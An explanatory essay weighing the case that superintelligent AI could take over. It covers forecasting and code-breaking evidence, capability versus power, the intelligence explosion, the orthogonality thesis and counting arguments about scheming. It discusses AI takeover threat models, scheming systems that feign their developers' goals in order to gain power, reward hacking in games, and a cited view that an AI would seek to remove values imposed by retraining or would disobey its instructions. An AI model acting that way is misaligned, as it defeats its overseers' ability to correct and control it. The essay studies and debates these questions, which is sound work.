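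These limits apply to people as well, and the side that predicts and plans better has an advantage in a contest, even if both do it imperfectly. How much better AI could be is partly an empirical question. In a live prediction tournament described by NYU Stern, people and AI models predicted which of two new ventures on the fundraising site Kickstarter would do better. The ventures had all launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody knew the results yet. The best model was right nearly four times in five, and the best human about three times in five. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model's advantage over chance was roughly three times the human's.

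That result comes from one narrow kind of forecast. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of unusually skilled people, and its *Not So Fast* disputes broader claims that AI has caught up with them. It objects that one comparison of the two used human forecasts from July 2024, which individuals made largely alone and seldom updated, even though skilled forecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable, because a fair test of AI against humanity would have to use human institutions at their best.

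### Competing with people who have AI tools

Human institutions at their best will also have AI. Grace points out that what counts as "human-level" rises as people's tools improve. An AI that makes art would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools about as capable as the most capable independent agents, those agents may never gain an overwhelming lead. An agent does have some advantages over a person with a tool, because it can keep the final goal in view throughout a task and doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. Grace thinks these advantages matter most in brief, fast tasks and least in large decisions, where people have time to consult a machine. People may also prefer a somewhat less capable tool if they aren't sure they can trust an agent.

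The Kickstarter tournament is evidence against part of this, because teams of humans and AI did no better than the best model alone. Where that is so, the person does not make the decision more accurate, and people with tools can keep up with an independent agent only by accepting their tools' answers. They would still have formal control but would be less able to notice bad advice. Tools therefore protect people best where a person can check an answer more easily than produce it.

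### Mistakes and failed attempts

Early systems may also be too flawed to take over. Every complex program has bugs and every human has mental flaws, so it would be surprising if the first AI systems able to attempt a takeover had none. Training tends to remove flaws that harm performance at trained tasks but can leave others. Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracy theories, for instance, didn't weaken his chess. A system can't rehearse taking over the planet, and its opponents could fight without computers or electricity, or delete it if they found out in time.

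One reply is that companies will train systems for most of the necessary skills anyway. A system that can run a multinational company must plan, persuade people, protect computer networks and manage engineers. No human is among the best in the world at all of these, but AI models have tended to improve at many things together as developers made them larger. A critic can answer that specialised systems may beat general ones, as a relay team of a swimmer, a cyclist and a runner would beat the best triathlete. In that case, a general system with goals of its own would face more capable specialised systems working for people.

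A failed attempt could also make the next one harder. If a rogue system did serious damage before people stopped it, governments would probably tighten security and put more money into safety. Systems might rebel too early, because one that waited to grow stronger would risk being overtaken by a rival with different goals. Defenders of the argument reply that people would keep building more capable systems after each failure. The disagreement is then about whether human defences would improve faster than AI does.

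In 2026, OpenAI responded to a warning about its AI systems while also relying more heavily on AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement-learning work, in which models learn by trial and reward, after what it called the "Hugging Face incident", and strengthened its security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, with faster growth after the incident. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents also rose by 62 percent between September and October.

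### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures the most important step in the argument, from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They replace intelligence with two concepts, capability and power, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is what it can change in the world, which also depends on its access, tools and authority. For example, a program may know how to run a bank but be unable to move any money because nobody has given it access to an account.

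On this view, people can let AI become more capable while limiting its power. Velikov's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists methods they have in mind, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of "least privilege", under which a system gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also expect there to be time to prepare. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society, and Narayanan put the timescale at decades in a conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

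The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts several observations made by people who see AI as a normal technology, including that systems can do more than they do reliably and that technology spreads slowly where safety is critical. It rejects their conclusion, arguing that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could be true even if the change took decades, so slow adoption mainly affects how long people have to respond.

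Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they criticise what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society, and observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share this belief with its chief executives. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they ask whether testing can become faster too. They see making AI systems behave well as only one of many defences against danger, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

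The distinction between capability and power exposes a gap in the premise, because skill at tasks is not the same as control over events. But the gap closes whenever a system can use its skill to gain access. People may grant it access for the commercial reasons Linch gives, or the system may persuade them to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversational AI could be more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to persuade. A system may also get past the security meant to limit its access, and the best evidence about that comes from code-breaking.

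In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. One researcher, who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, gave occasional advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Two copies of the model found the key step together, with one dismissing the idea as infeasible and the other working out how to use it.

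HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) explains that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain symmetry in the lattice would reduce the problem to one of about half the dimension. Claude found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for code-breakers, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and a single server can now recover a key in under four hours. The larger versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack, but the result effectively halved their key strength, and Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that the developers withdrew the scheme.

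This is the kind of exception that Grace allowed for, a small field in which one better mind can get ahead of everybody. The skill can also bring power without anyone's permission, because somebody who can forge signatures can pass off malicious software as a genuine update. The model gained no such power here. Nobody was using HAWK, and people chose the target, paid for the computing and published the result. The discovery improved security, because it exposed a weak scheme before anyone adopted it. But a secret attack on a widely used scheme could give that kind of power to whoever held it.

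The same project also produced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Checking the HAWK attack was much easier because they could run it and see whether the recovered key worked. Anthropic expects researchers to become the bottleneck as models produce more such results. If people can't keep up with the checking, they will have to slow the systems down or trust work they haven't verified.

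### Would an intelligence explosion settle the matter?

Good foresaw an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research and the resulting better systems speed it up further. This would answer several of the objections. If AI went from slightly to vastly superhuman within months, people would have little time to learn from failed attempts or build defences, and the first project to reach that level might have no rival able to restrain it. Even Vinding's limits on engines and power stations would offer less protection against a system that could get around human security at will.

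The premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Companies could add more and better systems every year until machines did most of the world's thinking. Grace compares total amounts of cognitive work. AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Steady growth might eventually reach the larger amount too. It would still be dangerous, though less so because people would have more years to respond.

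Whether a feedback loop explodes depends on how much each round of improvement adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 points. If every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points and never exceeds it. If every round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the eleventh round alone adds about 62 points, and the gains keep growing until something else limits them. Each round could also take days or decades. Grace notes that technology already helps to improve technology and that this has not produced an explosion. She also doubts the argument that small differences between the brains of humans and other apes made an enormous difference to ability. Some of those differences may have mainly helped people communicate, and AI developers might not find the same improvements at the same stage.

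The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical for related reasons. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a field needs ever more effort to keep the same pace. A single step that nobody knows how to speed up can also hold back progress. If AI did three quarters of AI research instantly and the remaining quarter took as long as before, research would go only four times as fast. Thorstad therefore thinks a prediction of long, accelerating growth needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. His argument makes a sudden leap less likely, but a fourfold acceleration would still be very large by the standards of most industries.

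OpenAI's figures show how far the loop has progressed at one company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly by type of work, with agents completing 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates of 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

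OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For its successor in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

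A test of open-ended research found a larger gap. Kapoor and Narayanan's team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions, then gave the questions to leading AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original researchers firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them because of poor data, and when criticised they added caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Still, these weaknesses would matter a great deal in a struggle for control. Unlike a code-breaker, who can test whether a key works, a system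 trying to outmanoeuvre governments would get slow and ambiguous feedback, and would have to recognise by itself when a plan was failing.

OpenAI's figures measure skill, and the company says people still set priorities and decide which systems to build and release. But its researchers are giving agents more of its work. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. When a separate question asked how much of the team's staff they would give up, the median was 40 percent. Researchers could still switch the agents off, but they would already lose a great deal by doing so.

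## Would a more intelligent mind come to have good values?

The argument's second premise is that intelligence does not guarantee friendliness. If it did, even a system powerful enough to override human control would be harmless. The premise is true if even one highly intelligent but unfriendly mind is possible. People may assume the opposite without noticing. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they perform better.

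### The orthogonality thesis

In the 2012 paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Each point on a graph with these axes stands for a possible agent. On this view, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

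As Bostrom notes, the orthogonality thesis doesn't mean that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing. It also doesn't mean that intelligence and good values are statistically unrelated in the systems people build, although *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the name suggests they are.

The three-step argument doesn't require the full orthogonality thesis. Its second premise, that intelligence is not inherently friendly, would be true if a superintelligence could care only about its owner's profits, even if none could care only about sand. So some objections to the thesis don't count against the premise. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, for example, argues that intelligence and goals can't be independent because an agent's intelligence depends on the body or machine through which it acts. Even if that is right, it gives no reason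 to expect the agent's goals to be good for humans.

### Arguments for the thesis

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A person who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know every fact, including any facts about right and wrong, and would still not act on them without a relevant desire.

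Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it could be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. A machine might also work so differently from a human that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

A more direct argument starts from how a planning program works. The program generates possible actions, predicts the consequences of each, and chooses the action whose consequences score best by some criterion. The goal matters only at the scoring stage. Suppose a program can predict how a city's water network will respond to any change in its pumps and valves, and its criterion is to keep as many homes supplied as possible. If somebody reverses the criterion, the program will cut off as many homes as possible, and its predictions will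 be just as good as before. In a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky wrote that an opponent of the thesis must think it "mysteriously impossible" to build such a planner for any criterion except the favoured one.

Many systems have no separate part that holds the goal. Armstrong acknowledges this about neural networks and human brains, and gets around the problem by combining two systems. Suppose people could build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any decision. They could connect it to a human-level AI with whatever goal they liked. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each option would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with that goal.

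Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* reaches the same conclusion by imagining aliens who pay a brilliant person a fortune to pursue an odd goal, such as making paperclips. The person would plan the work brilliantly to earn the money. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans, so it could do the job at least as well.

These arguments show that such minds could exist, but people might not be able to build them. Wei Dai, a commenter replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that the only practical routes to superintelligence might severely limit which goals it could have. One such route would be to copy the smartest humans into software and let the copies improve themselves. Attempts to build Oracles and general planners might fail until a superintelligence already existed.

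Existing AI systems provide some evidence against such limits. Dung points out that in reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, a rule for awarding points, and can train a system to do well by almost any rule. Some game-playing systems have collected points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung considers it an open question whether developers would have the same freedom with a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

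The other common evidence is that clever people can be cruel. Armstrong describes Charles Darwin as very humanitarian and Isaac Newton as vindictive. His examples of scientists who did evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological experiments on prisoners in the Second World War, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with homemade bombs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has replied to such examples that Nazis with doctorates and prestigious chairs were mostly mediocrities. That might show that better minds tend to have better values, but one brilliant and cruel person is enough to show that human intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. The evidence is weaker for minds far beyond ours, because a superintelligence may understand something that even the cleverest humans have missed.

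### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong also defends the thesis by listing what follows from denying it. Suppose somebody believes that no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal, G. That person must also believe the following:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
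3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with huge resources and a million years to work on it.
4. A human society with great resources and a strong desire to achieve G could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly capable system to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such a system.

As Armstrong says, the later claims follow from the first and show how strong it is, so these are not seven independent objections. He thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature, and he is surely right about a goal like making paperclips. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made enough paperclips, they would organise and make a great many.

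A critic who wants to show that superintelligence is safe must accept the list for every goal that would be bad for humans. Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the orthogonality thesis could fail for the systems that people build. "Incompleteness" means that these systems could not have certain large categories of goals. "Convergence" means that all superintelligences among them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis but might still leave many dangerous goals possible. Convergence would make people safe if the small set contained only good goals, but Armstrong finds it very unlikely. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He also argues that designers who wanted some other goal would do everything they could to prevent convergence, and they would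 have to fail every time.

Armstrong's second list covers superintelligences that people might actually build, and it is less damaging to his opponents. It includes the claims that nobody could ever build an Oracle and that a superintelligence could always trick its overseers, however careful. The claim about Oracles is hard to believe. But many people who fear AI already think a superintelligence could trick anyone, and he concedes that his argument from careful oversight fails for a "fantastically superhuman" machine.

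### The argument from moral truth

The strongest case against the second premise has four steps:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. They favour human survival.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would become friendly whatever goals it started with. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a version of this argument among the reasons people give for not worrying.

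The first step is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) compares it to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all reach the same result. If moral realism is false, a superintelligence has no such truths to find. It might still examine its values and make them more consistent, but its final values would depend on its initial ones.

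Sekatskaya thinks that if moral realism is true, humans and AI would have only "a decent chance" of agreeing about values, because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how to discover them. Mathematicians can settle many disagreements by checking a proof, but moral philosophers have no comparable test. A superintelligence could therefore be wrong about morality, or unable to tell which of several consistent moralities was true.

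The third step depends on motivational internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. Externalists disagree, and their standard example is the amoralist, a person who understands morality but doesn't care about it. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or fully rational in practical matters, and a superintelligence might be neither. Even an agent with some motivation to do right may have stronger conflicting desires, like a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking.

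Dung argues that strong internalism doesn't help either, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists accept that somebody could write excellent moral philosophy and be unmoved by it, but they deny that such a person is making genuine moral judgements. If a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would say it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting". Strong internalism makes the third step true by definition but makes the second step harder to establish, since a superintelligence could know everything philosophers have written without making any moral judgements in this sense.

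Moral realism and internalism both have many expert supporters. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Internalism had the support of 41 percent, and externalism 45 percent. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

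The fourth step can fail even if the other three hold. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book on what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested that people who could choose the machine's values might keep the Milky Way and give the rest of the accessible universe to hedonium. But if the true morality compelled the machine, people would have no such choice. Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist a superintelligence that was right to let humanity die out. That may be correct as ethics, but such a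 machine would not be friendly in this argument's sense, which requires that humans survive.

The case for safety therefore also needs all its steps to hold. The system would have to develop good values in time, because one that worked out the true morality a year after seizing power could already have done irreversible harm. If any step fails, developers might still build a friendly superintelligence, but they couldn't rely on its intelligence to make it friendly.

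### Would it see that some ends are not worth pursuing?

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be just as bad when it comes and that he will be the one who feels it. The essay argues that a fully rational person in his position would see that the day of the week doesn't matter, and that a mind millions of times smarter than John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals.

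The essay answers the objection that a machine might become good only at finding means to its ends. It argues that a system able to take over the world would need to reason well about almost everything, including abstract subjects such as mathematics, and that it would be odd if this ability did not extend to morality. Similarly, we wouldn't expect to meet a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, though we can imagine one. The essay also argues that an AI that experienced pleasure would recognise that pleasure is valuable, much as people have overcome some of their evolved instincts by thinking about them.

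Bostrom had already drawn a different lesson from Parfit's example in 2012. He argued that the man may be irrational but need not be unintelligent, because he could be superb at prediction and planning. A reader of the Forum essay added that the man has no false beliefs, so there is no fact that a cleverer version of him would discover, and that his problem is wanting something ridiculous. Another reader compared possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a consistent view of the world. In this comparison, reasoning leads a thinker from their starting point towards a nearby centre, but nothing marks one centre as the true one.

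The essay's author answered that reasoning not only makes beliefs consistent but also lets people grasp new truths, such as that some things aren't worth wanting. The two sides disagree about what intelligence includes. If it includes insight into which ends are worthwhile, a superintelligence would have that insight by definition, but we couldn't assume that a machine that excels at science and strategy is intelligent in this sense. The second premise is about the kind of intelligence that brings power, and the essay doesn't prove that this kind always brings moral insight.

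The essay's author gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 percent chance of being true. He agrees with a commenter that the real issue is how probable good values are, and he still gives AI about an 8 percent chance of ending humanity. The essay is a reason to think catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't refute the premise that intelligence is not inherently friendly.

### Would it change its own goals?

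Müller and Cannon consider four things that might stop a superintelligence from reflecting on its goals and improving them. They find all four implausible, since people sometimes change their goals. Häggström considers the same four and partly disagrees.

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It could not reflect on its goals. | False. By definition, a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that humans can. |
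| It could reflect on them but would not. | Uncertain. It would often reconsider its instrumental goals. How often it reconsidered its final goals might depend on its design. |
| It would reflect on them but never revise them. | Nearly true. It would rarely or never change a final goal, except in special situations. |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones. | False. A system's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. |

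The crucial answer is that a machine deciding whether to revise its goal would judge the new goal by its current one. Häggström explains this with Bostrom's paperclip maker. Suppose the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead it to make. If it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal. Greater intelligence would improve its estimates of the two numbers but give it no reason to compare anything else.

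Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the opposing team and make his old team more likely to lose, so the change would be bad by the standard of his current goal.

There are exceptions, where an AI would serve its current goal best by replacing it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its own goal. Häggström notes that the machine would do this under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory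 partly meant to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

Bostrom lists some milder exceptions, in which an agent has reason to change its own final goals. It might make promise-keeping one of them so that others will trust it in a deal. It might already want to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to justify. In all these cases the agent makes the change because it serves the agent's present goals, so it will become more moral only if those goals happen to favour that.

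The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond wanting to make paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent mind can stably hold any final goal. Anyone who believes in compelling moral truths will deny that assumption.

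The best evidence on the other side is that people seem to change even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food but still feels hungry. Häggström thinks people revise their goals partly because they don't know clearly what those goals are, whereas a machine might know its goals exactly. Both explanations are speculative, but the second premise doesn't depend on them, because it can be true even if some intelligent minds improve their goals.

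The same mechanism would protect good values. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Somebody who cares about babies would refuse to take it, even for a reward and with no fear of punishment. A superintelligence that cared about humans might likewise refuse to delete that concern, even if doing so would make it more efficient. Sekatskaya expects this only if the values are the system's own. She thinks it would treat values that developers imposed under threat of retraining as outside constraints and look for ways to remove them. If she and Häggström are both right, much depends on the values a system has when it first becomes able to protect them.

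### If intelligence did fix values

Armstrong pointed out in his 2012 post that if every superintelligence would arrive at the one true morality, its creators could do nothing to prevent this, so they could not control it. A government could not build a superintelligence that was loyal to the government above all, and humanity could not insist on its own survival if that conflicted with the true morality.

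One commenter objected that people who believe in such a convergence would welcome this result, because they want a machine that does what is right and see no need to control it. Armstrong replied that he knew quite a few people who believed in convergence and also expected humans to stay in charge, and who hadn't noticed the conflict. He called the argument "kinda neat" but didn't think it was strong. It works only against people who hold both beliefs, but those beliefs together would make superintelligence most reassuring.

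Sekatskaya accepts that an AI would be morally obliged to disobey its instructions if it discovered that they conflicted with the true morality. She expects it to object especially to any list of values that treats it as a mere tool.

### Could good values come with learning?

Some philosophers and scientists think good values might accompany intelligence even if no moral truth compels anyone. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to evidence in connected ways, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system with high general intelligence might pick up moral sensitivity as it learned, and developers could not easily remove it without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that this sensitivity is a skill, and that skills don't determine goals. A con artist, for instance, must be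 very sensitive to other people's hopes and fears.

Sekatskaya considers whether the need to cooperate could lead intelligent beings to good values. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to move through water, and any intelligent social beings may likewise arrive at similar norms because they need to live together. A species whose members freely killed others in their own group would probably die out. But she expects this to produce good values only where cooperation benefits everyone involved, and a superintelligence might eventually stop needing humans.

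The most detailed recent argument concerns language models. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, because they learn knowledge and values together from the same human writing. For example, a model's most likely continuations of "Killing innocent people is" are words such as "evil" or "morally wrong". A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will not propose human bodies as raw material, since nothing in its training text would make that a plausible suggestion.

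Heylighen adds that an AI with only one goal could not work in the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, software bugs and endless other problems, as well as every way its countermeasures might interfere with one another, and no computer could finish that task. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. In his view, humans and language models avoid it because their many learned values direct their attention to what matters.

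This second argument rules out a perfect maximiser, but an agent can pursue a single goal without considering everything. Chess programs beat every human without examining every possible game. The argument about training is stronger and gives a real reason to expect language models to start with something like human values. But it describes one way of building AI, while the second premise is about whether an intelligent system could be unfriendly at all. Human writing also includes fraud, propaganda and cruelty, so a model that learns from it learns how people do harm as well as why they condemn it.

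## How likely is it that trained AI systems will have bad goals?

A superintelligent system could have bad goals, but that possibility is weak evidence about whether the systems people build will have them. Concluding that catastrophe is probable requires evidence about how developers train AI systems and what goals those systems have afterwards.

### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

People often answer this question by citing the orthogonality thesis, although Bostrom stated it as a claim about what is possible in principle. The author of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims that people make under that name:

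- Possibility: almost any goal could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- Substantial chance: AI may well turn out unfriendly, so people should be cautious until they can be very confident that it won't.
- Near-independence: intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so AI will almost certainly be unfriendly.

The essay criticizes people for defending the possibility claim and then relying on one of the stronger ones. Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers mostly support the possibility claim, but some of their wording suggests a stronger one. For instance, Armstrong wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that a superintelligence is about equally likely to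 have any goal.

The essay's author ran two small polls among effective altruists, a movement where much of this debate takes place. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 respondents instead chose options about theoretical possibility. But someone had commented early on that the claim of no statistical relationship was clearly false, which probably discouraged people from choosing it. The author guesses that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as near-independence, a range too wide to show much more than that the confusion exists.

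If intelligence and goals are nearly independent, disaster is nearly certain only if good goals are rare to begin with. Suppose 99 of every 100 simple AI systems had good goals. If intelligence made no difference to goals, 99 of every 100 superintelligent systems would have good goals too.

Advanced AI systems might also tend to have good goals in practice, even if intelligence doesn't itself make them moral. The essay's author suggests that building AI with human-compatible goals may be about as easy as building any other kind. If so, most advanced systems would have such goals, since nearly all developers would prefer them. But the relationship between intelligence and goals could also make bad goals more likely. Bostrom thought that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to give a machine than a complicated human one. The author takes no position on which relationship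 is likely and argues only that the papers on orthogonality don't settle it.

### The counting argument

The usual argument for expecting bad goals is a counting argument. Only a tiny share of the vast number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a trained system will probably end up with a goal that isn't. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asked "why should we believe we will hit the target" if we have no specific reason to expect a goal from that tiny share.

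Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to creationists calculating that almost no random sequence of amino acids would make a working protein, and concluding that evolution could never have found one. The calculation is irrelevant because evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of assembling them from scratch, and working proteins often resemble one another. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent alike, so a small change to one can produce the other.

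Developers start from human writing and earlier AI systems, choose targets that reflect what people want, and study the results before the next attempt, so they aren't picking minds at random. The closest thing to a random pick is an untrained neural network, which produces only noise. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still build something disastrous, but denies that the number of possible minds makes this inevitable.

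The most detailed version of this objection is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024). The paper criticizes an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power later. Joseph Carlsmith had argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce one.

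Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. Suppose developers train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers:

1. With 10,000 possible values for each number, there are 100 million pairs, and 19,999 possible sums.
2. A function that assigns some sum to every pair could therefore take any of 19,999^100,000,000 forms, a number with about 430 million digits.
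3. The developers train the network on only 992 pairs. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer for all 992.
4. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers for nearly every other pair.

Networks like this one learn to add pairs they were not trained on, whereas a counting argument would predict that they memorise the 992 answers and fail on everything else. Networks can also learn bad functions if they are trained to, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training some to get the training examples right and other examples wrong. These networks were often very similar to the good ones, but ordinary training reliably missed them. Training therefore favours some functions enormously over others, and we can learn little about which one it will find by counting them.

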